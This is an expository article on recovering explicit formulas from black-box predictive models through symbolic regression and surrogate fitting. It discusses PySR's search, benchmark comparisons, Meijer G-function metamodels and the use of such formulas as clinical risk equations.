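# Recovering explicit equations from black-box models: symbolic regression, surrogate models and clinical risk equations

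## What it means to recover an equation from a black-box model

A predictive model takes in numbers that describe a case, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and returns a prediction, such as the chance of a heart attack. Some models do this with a calculation short enough to print. Others, such as neural networks and boosted tree ensembles (sums of many small decision trees), use thousands or millions of fitted numbers. A trained model of this kind is called a black-box model because nobody can follow its computation by reading those numbers, although its predictions are easy to obtain.

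Recovering an equation from a black-box model means finding a short formula whose outputs stay close to the model's. The formula is a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to the black-box model's predictions. This is a form of post-hoc explanation because it explains the model after training. The usual tool is symbolic regression, which searches for both the form and the constants of a formula. Ordinary regression fixes the form in advance, such as a straight line, and finds only the constants. Ferguson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Introduction to using symbolic regression for interpretable machine learning in healthcare*, give a simple example in which a search over measurements of mass, acceleration and force finds F = m × a.

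### The task in mathematical terms

Alaa and van der Schaar (2019), in *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels*, gave the task a compact statement. Let f(x) be the black-box model, where x is the list of inputs, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The analyst has query access, which means being able to submit inputs and read the outputs, and nothing more. The analyst also picks a class G of allowed formulas. The best surrogate g* is the member of G with the smallest average squared difference from the model:

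g* = the g in G that minimises ∫ (g(x) − f(x))² dx

The integral runs over every possible combination of inputs. A computer cannot evaluate them all, so it queries the model at a large number of random input points and averages the squared differences between the model's output and the formula's. The expression does not include real outcomes, so a formula can score perfectly even if the model is wrong about every patient.

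The choice of G depends on who will read the result. Alaa and van der Schaar would allow exotic functions familiar to physicists in formulas written for them, but might limit medical formulas to plain algebra. They also limit their approach to models with a small or moderate number of inputs, each meaningful on its own.

Length matters as well as fit. A formula's complexity is usually the number of terms it contains or the number of nodes in its expression tree, a diagram with operators at the branching points and variables and constants at the tips. Shorter formulas tend to fit worse, so many programs return the Pareto front, the set of formulas for which no alternative is both shorter and better fitting.

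### A model with two inputs

One small model will serve as an example throughout. Suppose a black box predicts some medical event from age, a, and blood pressure, b, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, and suppose that its hidden computation amounts to this:

log-odds of the event = −3 + 2a + b + 1.5ab

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), so a risk of 20% means odds of one to four. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, but log-odds can take any value, which makes them convenient for adding up effects. Logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes in medicine, adds the effects of its predictors on the log-odds scale. Bonnett, Snell and colleagues (2019) explain in *Guide to presenting clinical prediction models for use in clinical settings* that each coefficient is the change in log-odds for a one-unit increase in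 its predictor, and that a log-odds value L converts to a risk by p = exp(L) / (1 + exp(L)).

From the lowest age and blood pressure to the highest, the log-odds rise from −3 to 1.5, and the risk rises from about 4.7% to about 82%.

| a | b | Log-odds | Risk | Risk from the best formula without ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 27% | 35% |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 12% | 16% |
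| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 82% | 75% |

The term 1.5ab is an interaction, the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects. Raising age alone from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the log-odds and raising blood pressure alone adds 1, but raising both adds 4.5. Interactions must be reported with their scale, because effects that add up on the log-odds scale may not add up on the risk scale. Without the product term, raising both inputs would still increase risk by 45 percentage points, to 50%, compared with 22 points for age alone and 7 for blood pressure alone, because the conversion from log-odds to risk is nonlinear.

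A reader who has the formula can answer questions about the model with school algebra. For example, the effect of age on the log-odds is 2 + 1.5b, so it is 2 at the lowest blood pressure and 3.5 at the highest.

The last column of the table shows the result of the minimisation when G contains only formulas that add up separate effects. The closest such formula on the log-odds scale is −3.375 + 2.75a + 1.75b. It captures 98% of the variation in the model's log-odds across the square of possible inputs, but it omits the interaction and puts the risk of an old patient with low blood pressure at 35%, where the model gives 27%.

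Complexity depends on how a formula is written. The original form has thirteen nodes. The same function can be rewritten as (1.5a + 1)(b + 4/3) − 13/3, which has eleven nodes but which most readers would find harder to interpret.

### Three routes to a formula

A symbolic regression program takes a table with input columns and one target column, and it searches the same way wherever the target numbers came from. This makes it easy to lose track of whether a published formula describes data or a trained model. For instance, Ferguson and colleagues list the method of Alaa and van der Schaar among the variants of symbolic regression for learning from data. The method can be used that way, but its inventors built it to imitate trained models.

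In distillation, the target column holds the predictions of a trained model. The example model returns 82% every time it is queried at (1,1), so the targets have no noise, and the analyst can generate as many rows as the computing budget allows. The resulting formula describes what the model computes over the range of inputs queried. If the model has learned a quirk of one hospital's records, a good distilled formula will include that quirk, as an auditor would want. The formula is reliable evidence about disease only to the extent that the model is.

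When a formula is fitted directly to outcomes, the target column records what happened to each patient. Among a hundred patients at (1,1), about 82 have a 1 in that column and 18 have a 0, and the search has to estimate the underlying risk from these values. The resulting formula is itself a prediction model and carries no information about any black box. Ferguson and colleagues think this kind of search is better suited to exploration and prediction than to confirming hypotheses. They warn that small changes in the training data can produce very different formulas, that symbolic regression "remains scarcely tested in healthcare", and that its value over other machine learning methods is unproven. A term's appearance in a single fitted formula is therefore weak evidence that the term reflects biology.

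A trained model can also suggest terms for an ordinary regression. An analyst inspects the black box, notices that age (a) and blood pressure (b) seem to interact, and adds the product ab to a logistic regression. The analyst then estimates every coefficient afresh from patients' outcomes, so the final equation contains none of the black box's own numbers. Tools for the inspection step already existed in 2019, when Alaa and van der Schaar cited GA2M, an additive model with added pairwise terms, and NIT, a method for separating the interactions inside a neural network. If the coefficient on ab comes out near zero, the patient data do not support the suggestion. The regression cannot substitute for the black box, since it may leave out most of what the black box computes. If the same patients are used to train the model and to test the suggested term, the usual p-value overstates the evidence.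 Testing the term on new patients avoids this problem.

### Matching the model and matching the patients

A distilled formula can be judged on its faithfulness and on its accuracy. Faithfulness, called fidelity in many papers, is how closely a surrogate reproduces the model it describes. Accuracy is how well a model or formula predicts the real outcome. A bad model can have a perfectly faithful surrogate. A rather unfaithful surrogate may also predict new patients better than its model does, if the model has memorised noise in its training data that the short formula is too simple to reproduce.

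Bonnett and colleagues say that when researchers simplify a clinical model, for example into a bedside points score, they should validate the simplified version itself and compare its performance with that of the full model. The same reasoning applies to a distilled equation, because once clinicians use the equation to compute risks, the accuracy that matters is the equation's rather than the original network's.

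Two common measures of accuracy for risk predictions are AUROC and calibration. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Survival studies often report the closely related concordance index, or C-index. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in five patients given a risk of 20% will go on to have the outcome.

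AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so it can miss large errors in their values. If every risk in the example were halved, the AUROC would not change, but a patient whose true risk is 82% would be told 41%. Yet calibration gets less attention in practice. Russo, Mariani and colleagues (2021), in *Development and Validation of Prognostic Models for Oral Squamous Cell Carcinoma*, reviewed six models of survival in mouth cancer. A C-index was reported for all six, but calibration was reported for only four. A matching AUROC also doesn't establish that a surrogate is faithful to its model, because the two can rank patients equally well overall and still disagree about individuals.

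### Why medicine asks for written equations

A risk equation is an explicit formula that turns patient characteristics into a probability or score for an outcome. Medicine has used them for decades. *Why did European Radiology reject my radiomic biomarker paper?* gives the Nottingham Prognostic Index for breast cancer as a simple example. The index is 0.2 times the tumour's diameter in centimetres, plus the nodal stage, plus the tumour grade, and lower scores predict better survival. A doctor can work out on paper that a 2 cm tumour of nodal stage 1 and grade 2 scores 3.4. The doctor can also see that five extra centimetres of diameter add as much to the score as one step in grade, and can question whether that is sensible.

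Other researchers need the equation too. Bonnett and colleagues say it is essential to publish the full model equation, because nobody else can test the model on other patients without it. The radiology article compares a model published without its equation to a recipe without quantities. It also reports that the FRAX calculator has drawn considerable criticism for its concealed equation, while the QRISK calculator improved greatly after reviewers got access to its data and formula.

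Many published models fail this test, and machine learning is only part of the reason. *External validation of 87 clinical prediction models supporting clinical decisions* excluded 262 of 922 models for breast cancer patients (28%) because their publications lacked the detail needed to calculate a new patient's risk. The record is worse in psychiatry, where *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* found the complete equation for only 20 of 106 models built by regression, a method that always yields an equation. The other 86 were black boxes to readers only because their equations were not fully reported.

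In cancer staging, the preference for equations has become closer to a rule. The American Joint Committee on Cancer (AJCC) maintains a system for staging tumours by how far they have spread. It wanted to add individual risk calculations, and *American Joint Committee on Cancer acceptance criteria for inclusion of risk models* (2016) set out the conditions, which a group of its experts had discussed at a two-day meeting. According to The ASCO Post, the group concentrated on performance, clarity of implementation and clinical relevance. Alaa and van der Schaar cite the criteria as requiring prognostic models to be transparent equations, and they present distillation as a way to meet that requirement with machine learning.

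That would meet the AJCC's requirement about form, but the AJCC has many others. Russo and colleagues count thirteen inclusion criteria and three exclusion criteria. *Incorporating Prognostic Biomarkers into Risk Assessment Models and TNM Staging* reports that, in prostate cancer, the committee approved models only for metastatic disease that no longer responds to hormone-lowering treatment. It approved none for localised tumours under its strict criteria, which included overall survival as the endpoint and evidence that a model generalises.

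### From physical laws to trained models

Computer searches for equations predate the black-box models they are now used to describe. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces them to BACON, a program by Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues that looked for constant ratios, products and differences among measured quantities and rediscovered forms of known scientific laws. In 1992 the computer scientist John Koza published *Genetic Programming*, a book on evolving computer programs by selection, recombination and mutation. Because a formula is a very small program, the method can also evolve equations, and symbolic regression was among Koza's test problems. Evolutionary search of this kind is still the dominant approach.

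The method became widely known among scientists in 2009, when Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson published *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*. They recorded the motion of oscillators and pendulums, then ran an evolutionary search on the recordings that found conservation laws and equations of motion without prior knowledge of physics. Despite the word "distilling" in the title, the search worked directly on physical measurements, with no trained model in between.

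Methods for explaining trained models had meanwhile developed separately. LIME, SHAP and similar methods estimated how much each input contributed to a single prediction, but could not show the shape of the relationship the model had learned. In 2019, Alaa and van der Schaar proposed combining the two approaches by applying formula search to the model as a whole. Instead of evolution, they used gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that also trains neural networks, on a flexible family of functions called Meijer G-functions. One of their demonstrations used a model of breast cancer mortality.

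In the summary that NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper, the reviewers welcomed the idea. Their main concerns were that the evaluation was limited and that calling the resulting formulas "interpretable" needed more support. *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions* (2023) raises the second concern again, arguing that training is very unlikely in practice to settle on parameters a person can interpret. It instead builds formulas from simple functions such as exponentials, tunes their constants by gradient descent, and returns to genetic programming to search for the overall form.

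## How symbolic regression searches for a formula

A symbolic regression program has to find a formula's form and its constants together. The constants are easier because, for a given form, ordinary numerical methods can adjust them step by step until the fit stops improving. The form can't be adjusted gradually because its changes are discrete, such as replacing addition with multiplication. Most programs therefore use genetic programming, the evolutionary method from Koza's 1992 book.

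### Evolving a formula

In the basic procedure described by Ferguson and colleagues, the program first creates a population of random expression trees. It then computes a loss for each one, usually the average squared difference between the formula's output and the target column. Formulas with a lower loss are more likely to survive. Crossover makes new formulas by swapping branches between pairs of survivors. Mutation then replaces a piece of a new formula at random, and the program tunes the constants in some of the resulting formulas. The cycle repeats until time runs out or the loss is low enough.

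The example model, −3 + 2a + b + 1.5ab, shows how these steps build on one another. Suppose that a and b are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the population contains −3 + 2a and a(b + 1). The formula −3 + 2a has a loss of 1.08. Crossover can replace its a with a(b + 1), which gives −3 + 2a(b + 1) and a loss of 0.19. Tuning the three constants then gives −2.5 + 3a(b + 0.42) and cuts the loss to 0.021. If a mutation replaces a with a + c, where c is a constant, another round of tuning gives 1.5(a + 2/3)(b + 4/3) − 13/3, which equals the model's formula exactly.

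Before tuning, the child formula fits about twelve times worse than the best formula without an interaction, but after tuning it fits only a third worse. A program that compared the two formulas before tuning would probably have discarded the branch that led to the right answer.

PySR, an open-source program by Miles Cranmer of the University of Cambridge, follows this scheme with some additions. According to PySR's *API Reference*, it keeps 31 separate populations of 27 formulas by default. To choose a parent, it draws 15 formulas from one population and picks the best with a probability of 0.982, otherwise moving down the ranking. The parent nearly always mutates, because crossover accounts for less than 3% of steps. Rotation, which regroups neighbouring operators in the tree, has half of the total mutation weight, while adding a node has 29% and deleting one has 10%. Rarer mutations change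 an operator, exchange one input for another or adjust a constant slightly. The child replaces the oldest formula in its population rather than the worst, which prevents an early formula that happens to score well from dominating permanently.

After a batch of these steps, PySR simplifies its formulas with a few algebraic rules, such as merging 2 × 3 into 6. It tunes the constants in some formulas with BFGS, a standard optimiser that uses the slope of the loss. Good formulas also migrate between populations. A default search repeats this loop 100 times, for a few million mutations in all.

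Evolved formulas tend to grow longer without fitting much better. In *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression*, Morales and Sheppard (2025) describe this growth, known as bloat, as a significant drawback of genetic programming because it slows the search and makes the results harder to read. PySR caps formulas at 30 nodes by default. When comparing candidates, it also penalizes formulas whose length is already common in the population, so that the search keeps exploring short ones. Throughout the run, it saves the formula with the lowest loss at each length. The saved formulas that fit better than every shorter one form the Pareto front.

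### Choosing one formula from the front

A front can hold a dozen or more formulas, and most users want one. PySR gives each formula a score, which is the fall in the logarithm of the loss per added node. If a formula has n₂ nodes and loss L₂, and the next shorter one on the front has n₁ nodes and loss L₁, then

score = ln(L₁ / L₂) / (n₂ − n₁)

A score of 0.7 means that each extra node roughly halves the loss. By default, PySR picks the formula with the highest score among those whose loss is less than 1.5 times the lowest loss on the front. This limit keeps it from choosing a crude formula just because the first few nodes sharply reduced the loss. Users can also have PySR pick the formula with the lowest loss, or the one with the highest score regardless of loss.

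Suppose a search on the example model returned only these formulas:

| Formula | Nodes | Loss | Score | Loss within 1.5 times the lowest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 1 | 0.901 | – | No |
| A line in a | 5 | 0.271 | 0.30 | No |
| A line in a and b | 9 | 0.0156 | 0.71 | No |
| The true form, factored | 11 | 0.0001 | 2.53 | Yes |

The last loss, 0.0001, is an assumed value. With perfectly tuned constants, it would be zero apart from rounding, and the score would have no useful meaning. The assumed loss gives a cutoff of 0.00015, so only the true form qualifies. The true form also has the highest score, because its two extra nodes cut the loss by a factor of 156.

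A thorough search would find a better nine-node formula than the plain line, the product (a + 1.25)(b + 2.25) − 5.94, which has a loss of only 0.0017. PySR would still choose the eleven-node form, but the product is a close rival, and multiplying it out gives an interaction coefficient of 1 instead of 1.5.

### Neural search methods

Some researchers use neural networks in place of evolution, or alongside it. An equation learner is a small network whose units compute operations such as multiplication or sine. Gradient descent trains its weights, a pruning step removes unneeded connections, and the remaining connections define a formula. Ferguson and colleagues note that these formulas tend to be long, because each layer still mixes its inputs with fitted weights. Dividing a by b also disrupts training when b approaches 0, because a/b grows without limit.

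In reinforcement learning, a recurrent network generates a formula as a sequence of tokens, one at a time, where each token is an operator, a variable or a constant. The program measures how well the finished formula fits the data and uses the result as a reward, which makes the network more likely to generate formulas similar to those that fit well. No gradient has to pass through the formula itself, so it is easy to forbid certain operators or combinations.

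A pretrained transformer learns to infer equations before it receives the user's data. Developers generate many random equations, compute data points from each, and train the transformer to output the equation when given the points. A new dataset then needs only a pass through the network instead of a long search. Some of these transformers produce a skeleton, a formula with placeholders for its constants, such as c₁ + c₂a + c₃b + c₄ab, and an optimiser then fits the constants. Ferguson and colleagues warn that transformers perform poorly on data that do not resemble their training equations. Other systems combine the approaches, for instance by evolving the formulas that a network proposes, and some recent ones use general-purpose language models to propose formulas.

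### How the methods compare

The main benchmark is SRBench. William La Cava and colleagues introduced its large-scale version in *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (2021), which compares 14 symbolic regression methods and 7 other machine learning methods on 252 problems. The true formula is known for 130 of these, and most of those formulas come from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. The other 122 are called "black-box" problems only because nobody knows a formula for the data. The methods fit the data directly, with no trained model in between.

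*SRBench++*, a follow-up, reports the main result that recent methods based on genetic programming tended to do best on real-world tables. The mix of problems weakens that finding, because 62 of the 122 are Friedman problems, according to *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025). These are synthetic datasets from a single family, so a method that suited the family could rank higher without being better in general.

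Imai Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, rebuilt the benchmark with 25 methods and only 24 datasets. They dropped candidates that were too easy, grouped the rest by size and by how earlier methods had performed, and took one from each of 12 groups, limiting Friedman problems to a quarter. The other 12 datasets, such as Kepler's planetary data, concern known physical laws or empirical relationships. Every method ran 30 times on each dataset, using three quarters of the rows for training and the rest for testing. Each method had up to six hours to tune its settings and one hour for the final search, on a single processor core.

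For the datasets without a known formula, the main comparison uses each method's best test R² (the share of variation that a formula explains) from 30 runs. This is optimistic because a user with one dataset and one run will usually do worse. Brush, GP-GOMEA and GPZGD, all based on genetic programming, were among the highest scorers, and most of the leading methods tune constants during the search. No method was best on every dataset, and some methods with poor overall results were still the best on a particular dataset.

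The physical laws were harder to recover. Only one method, ITEA, found a first-principles equation, which relates the brightness of certain pulsating stars to their pulsation period. For Kepler's data on six planets, the formula closest to the law in fit and length was 1.98 tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78. Its R² rounds to 1.00, but its form is wrong because Kepler's law is a power law. Many smooth curves fit so few points almost perfectly, so the fit alone cannot identify the law.

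The 2025 edition included five neural or partly neural programs, but Imai Aldeia and colleagues name none of them among the leaders. The comparison isn't entirely even, because at least one transformer method stopped long before its time limit, and the single-core limit held back programs designed to evolve many populations in parallel, including PySR. Several of those researchers also developed methods in the test. Still, Ferguson and colleagues also concluded in October 2026 that reinforcement learning and pretrained transformers lag behind genetic algorithms in recent independent evaluations.

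*Symbolic Regression via Latent Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports results for LEE, a newer method designed to find very short formulas. On 116 noise-free Feynman problems, its average R² was 0.884, with an average complexity of about 10. On 63 problems without a known formula, R² fell to 0.559 at a complexity of 9. The figures barely changed across ten trials, so bad luck in the search does not explain the drop. Formulas this short seem to suit textbook physics much better than data without a known formula.

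### Why two searches give different formulas

The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. With four arithmetic operators and three kinds of leaf (a, b or a constant), there are 36 trees of three nodes, 864 of five nodes and about 31 million of eleven. At 29 nodes, just under PySR's default limit, the count exceeds 10²². With ten inputs instead of two, the number of eleven-node trees rises to about 76 billion. Many of these trees compute the same function, but detecting the duplicates takes computation, and the program must also tune the constants in every form it does not rule out.

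No known shortcut avoids the problem in general. Marco Virgolin and Solon Pissis proved in 2022 that symbolic regression is NP-hard, so a method that always found the best formula quickly could also be used to solve a huge class of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Particular cases can still be easy, including the example model. But when a search stops, the user generally can't tell whether it missed a better formula of the same length.

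The starting population and the mutations are also random, so a different random seed can lead to a different formula from the same data. PySR can repeat a run exactly if the user fixes the seed and turns off parallel processing, but the formula may still depend on which seed the user chose.

Kammerer, Kronberger and Winkler (2024), in *Bias and Variance Analysis of Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods*, measured how much this matters for predictions. They took the formulas that ten methods produced in the 2021 SRBench for 116 Feynman problems at four noise levels. Each method had ten formulas per problem, each from a different random sample of the data. They evaluated each set of ten formulas on 10,000 new points and calculated how widely the outputs spread around their average and how far that average was from the true value.

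Two genetic programming methods, Operon and GP-GOMEA, had the lowest errors, and their outputs also changed little from sample to sample. Operon's formulas were some of the longest in the comparison, so length did not make its predictions unstable. ITEA, which restricts the forms a formula can take, also gave fairly consistent outputs, but they were consistently further from the correct values.

This is reassuring for someone who only wants predictions, but less so for someone who wants to interpret the terms, because Kammerer and colleagues compared outputs and left the structure of the formulas to future work. Formulas with similar outputs can still differ in what they imply. In the running example, the nine-node product never differs from the true model by more than about 0.125 in log-odds, yet its interaction is a third smaller. Even moderate noise in the data will often make the two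 indistinguishable. The Feynman problems are also artificial and have few inputs, so predictions could well be less stable on clinical data.

A sensible response is to repeat the search and count how often each term appears. In *Asymptotics-guided learning and symbolic regression for dispersive resonances* (2026), a physics study of resonators, ten runs with different seeds produced 20 formulas for a single resonator and 40 for a coupled pair. The paper tabulates the frequency of each kind of term and warns against reading any single formula as a unique law. A term that appears in nearly every run deserves more attention than one that appears twice. But runs on the same data can also agree on a pattern that exists only in those data, so it is worth resampling the patients as well as changing the seed.

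### Searching a trained model's outputs

Distillation removes some of these difficulties because its targets are noise-free and easy to produce in bulk. Estimating an 82% risk from outcomes to within two percentage points would take about 1,400 patients with identical inputs, while a trained model returns its own estimate in a single query. The analyst can also query combinations of inputs that are rare among real patients.

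With exact targets, PySR neither drops nor understates the interaction in the worked example, but noise could make it do either. If the targets carried random errors with a variance of 0.05, every loss would rise by about that amount, to 0.066 for the line in a and b and 0.050 for the true form. Both would then meet PySR's condition, and PySR would choose the line, which would have the higher score (0.40 against 0.13) but omits the interaction. If the search had also found the nine-node product, PySR would choose that instead and understate the interaction by a third.

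They can also make the default rule less useful. A short formula seldom matches a real network exactly, and without noise to limit the fit, the loss may keep falling as the formula grows. The condition on loss can then exclude all but the longest formulas. Anyone distilling a model should look at the whole front and decide how much error is acceptable, instead of taking the formula the program selects.

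The larger limitation is that the formula reproduces the model's errors. If a network was trained on few older patients with high blood pressure and learned an interaction of 0.5 when the true value is 1.5, a search on its outputs could recover 0.5 to several decimal places, and further queries to the network would not correct the error.

Several methods nevertheless train a neural network first, even when the goal is an equation for the data. AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, uses a network to look for symmetries and for parts of the problem that can be solved separately. In the comparison by Kammerer and colleagues, AI Feynman was the most accurate of the ten methods on noise-free data but the least accurate at the highest noise level, so training a network first does not guarantee protection from noise.

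Morales and Sheppard's method, SeTGAP, distils a trained model by examining one input at a time. It fixes the other inputs at random values, varies the chosen one, and records the model's outputs. Repeating this with other fixed values gives several curves. A transformer then proposes skeletons that could describe all the curves for that input.

In the example model, fixing b at 0 gives −3 + 2a, and fixing it at 1 gives −2 + 3.5a. Both have the skeleton c₁ + c₂a, but the slope changes from 2 to 3.5, so c₂ must depend on b. SeTGAP keeps the best skeletons for each input and uses genetic programming to merge them, adding one input at a time while preserving their structure. A genetic algorithm, which evolves lists of numbers instead of formulas, then sets the constants.

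Morales and Sheppard report that SeTGAP consistently recovered the structure of the original equations in their tests, unlike the two genetic programming methods, three neural methods and one hybrid they compared it with. Its prediction errors were lower than or comparable to those of the other methods. The test equations were known, and the trained networks could approximate them well. These results show that the method can recover a simple law from a network trained on data that follow one, but the data used to train a clinical network may not follow a simple law.

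In *Neural Symbolic Regression Using Deep Learning and Sparse Modeling*, Ravi Kumar and Sumitra (2026) also train a neural network before looking for a formula. They build a library of candidate terms by applying eight functions, such as sine and the square, to each input and multiplying the results in pairs. The library has 80 terms for two inputs and 2,960 for ten. The network learns to predict the target from these terms, which supposedly smooths out noise. LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, then selects the terms for the formula.

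On three of four small test equations, they report lower errors than PySR and SINDy, an established method that also selects terms from a library. For x⁵ + x⁴ + x³ + x² + x, the typical error was 0.012, compared with 0.080 for PySR and 0.043 for SINDy. PySR had the lowest error on the fourth equation.

The details undercut this explanation, however. Both the printed equation for the LASSO step and the published code fit the formula to the original data, not to the network's outputs. As described, the network has no influence on which terms LASSO selects, so this is not distillation. The SINDy baseline is also a sparse regression on the same library, so it is nearly the same procedure as the LASSO step that is supposed to outperform it. The formula shown for the fifth-degree polynomial contains x⁴ and x⁵, although the stated library stops at x³ and includes only products of terms from different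 inputs. PySR's poor result is also odd, since that polynomial needs just 17 nodes, and PySR's runs averaged only 25 seconds. To test whether the network helps, the researchers would need to run LASSO once on the network's outputs and once on the original data, then compare the two formulas.

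## Formulas fitted by gradient descent

Gradient descent can tune a formula's constants, but it cannot make the discrete changes of form that genetic programming makes. One solution is to fit a family of functions with adjustable parameters that includes many familiar formulas as special cases. In the family x^c · e^(−kx), for instance, c = 2 and k = 0 give x², while c = 0 and k = 1 give e^(−x). An optimiser can move between these formulas by adjusting c and k, so it fits the form and the constants together.

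The drawback is that most settings in this small family lie between the familiar ones. If an optimiser stops at c = 1.93 and k = 0.08, the formula may fit the data very well, but few readers could say what it means.

### Building functions of many inputs from functions of one

The family above takes one input, while a clinical model may take ten. Most of the methods in this section bridge the gap with a theorem that the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1957. It states that addition and continuous functions of one input are enough to build any continuous function of several inputs. For d inputs, each between 0 and 1,

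f(x₁, …, x_d) = Σᵢ Gᵢ( Σⱼ hᵢⱼ(xⱼ) )

Each inner function h transforms one input, and each outer function G acts on a sum of the transformed inputs. For d inputs, the formula uses at most 2d + 1 outer functions, which is five for two inputs and 21 for ten.

The example model with age a and blood pressure b needs only one outer function:

−3 + 2a + b + 1.5ab = 1.5 exp( ln(a + 2/3) + ln(b + 4/3) ) − 13/3

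The logarithms turn the product into a sum, and the exponential turns it back.

The theorem guarantees that suitable functions exist, but they can be too jagged for any practical method to learn. In 1989 Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio called the theorem irrelevant to neural networks for this reason. The methods below use its structure with smooth functions, and usually far fewer of them, so the guarantee no longer applies.

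### Meijer G-functions

For their one-input functions, Alaa and van der Schaar chose a family that the Dutch mathematician Cornelis Meijer introduced in 1936. A Meijer G-function is an integral along a path in the complex plane:

G(x) = (1/2πi) ∫ [N(s) / D(s)] xˢ ds

N(s) = Γ(b₁ − s) ··· Γ(b_m − s) · Γ(1 − a₁ + s) ··· Γ(1 − a_n + s)

D(s) = Γ(1 − b_{m+1} + s) ··· Γ(1 − b_q + s) · Γ(a_{n+1} − s) ··· Γ(a_p − s)

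Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial beyond whole numbers. The parameters a₁ to a_p and b₁ to b_q can take any real value, so gradient descent can adjust them. The user has to fix in advance the whole numbers m, n, p and q, which determine how many parameters there are and where each one appears.

The simplest useful case has a single parameter, b₁ = 0, which leaves the integral of Γ(−s)xˢ. The function Γ(−s) becomes infinite at s = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each of these points contributes one term to the integral, and the terms add up to 1 − x + x²/2 − x³/6 + …, which is the series for e^(−x). Other settings give other functions:

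| m, n, p, q | a | b | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | none | 0 | e^(−x) |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | none | 1 | x · e^(−x) |
| 1, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | log(1 + x) |
| 1, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | x · log(1 + x) |
| 1, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.1 | A hypergeometric function that few readers would recognise |

Sines, cosines, powers and Bessel functions are also special cases. But the last row differs from the logarithm by 0.1 in one parameter, and nearly all settings are more like that row than the other rows.

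### Symbolic metamodels

Alaa and van der Schaar call their surrogate a symbolic metamodel, meaning a model of a model. They approximate the derivative of a G-function with respect to each parameter by a power of x times another G-function, so the software that evaluates the formula can also evaluate its gradient. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Draw input points uniformly at random and query the black-box model at each one.
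2. Adjust all the parameters by gradient descent until the loss stops falling.
3. Check whether every fitted function belongs to the class that the user allows, such as polynomials or closed-form expressions.
4. If one does not, try small random changes to its parameters in search of a nearby function that does.
5. If that fails too, replace the function with a Chebyshev polynomial, a standard approximation that keeps the error small across a whole interval.

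Because of the last step, a polynomial in the result is only weak evidence that the model computes a polynomial. The search may simply have found no acceptable function nearby.

The description starts from Kolmogorov's theorem, but the implementation is much simpler. It drops the outer functions and adds the product of each pair of inputs as an extra input:

g(x) = Σᵢ gᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ gᵢⱼ(xᵢxⱼ)

This is an additive model with products among its inputs. It fits the running example exactly, with 2a, b and 1.5ab as three of its terms. However, *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions* points out that it cannot represent x₁x₂x₃. It also cannot represent the formula in the 2019 paper's opening illustration, where a network predicts cardiovascular risk from age x₁ and blood pressure x₂, and the metamodel is x₁x₂(1 − x₂e^(−x₁)). The joint effect in that formula depends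 on more than the product x₁x₂, so no choice of the functions gᵢⱼ can reproduce it.

Alaa and van der Schaar first compared two versions of their method with gplearn, an open-source genetic programming library, on four known functions of one input. The table gives the R² of each result.

| Function | Metamodel, polynomials only | Metamodel, closed-form expressions | gplearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−3x) | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.970 |
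| x/(x + 1)² | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.981 |
| sin x | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| J₀(10√x) | −4.75 | 0.999 | 0.116 |

J₀ is a Bessel function, which oscillates several times over this range. The closed-form version identified it, while the polynomial version fit worse than a constant (a negative R²). For e^(−3x), the closed-form version returned x^0.000004 · e^(−2.99x), which a reader can easily simplify to the original function.

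All four of gplearn's formulas contain only arithmetic, so the gap may partly reflect which functions it had available. The closed-form result printed for sin x, 1.4x^1.12, looks like a misprint, because it equals 1.4 at x = 1, where sin x is 0.84, and its R² over the interval is about −0.1. The test functions take only one input, so they cannot test the pairwise products.

Another experiment did use trained models, on three synthetic problems with ten inputs, only some of which mattered. For each problem, the researchers trained a network with 200 hidden units, fitted a metamodel to it, and used the metamodel's slopes to rank the inputs for 1,000 cases. The rankings were competitive with those of L2X, a method built for that task. This supports using metamodels to find the relevant inputs, but a formula can produce good rankings and still have the wrong form.

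### Symbolic Pursuit

The additive design has d(d + 1)/2 terms, or 55 for ten inputs, which is too many to read. It also fits all the terms at once with the same values of m, n, p and q, although e^(−x) and log(1 + x) need different values. Trying every combination of five settings per term would take about 3 × 10³⁸ fits for 55 terms.

*Learning outside the Black-Box* (Crabbe, Zame and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by adding one term at a time. Its method, Symbolic Pursuit, adapts projection pursuit, a statistical technique from the 1980s. Each term applies a G-function to a projection, a weighted sum of the inputs such as 0.8a + 0.6b. The method looks for the weights and G-function that best fit the error left by the earlier terms. It then readjusts the earlier terms and repeats until the remaining error is small enough.

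Adding a term takes only five fits, one for each of five settings of m, n, p and q. Crabbe and colleagues prove that these settings cover powers, exponentials, logarithms, sines and several other families of functions.

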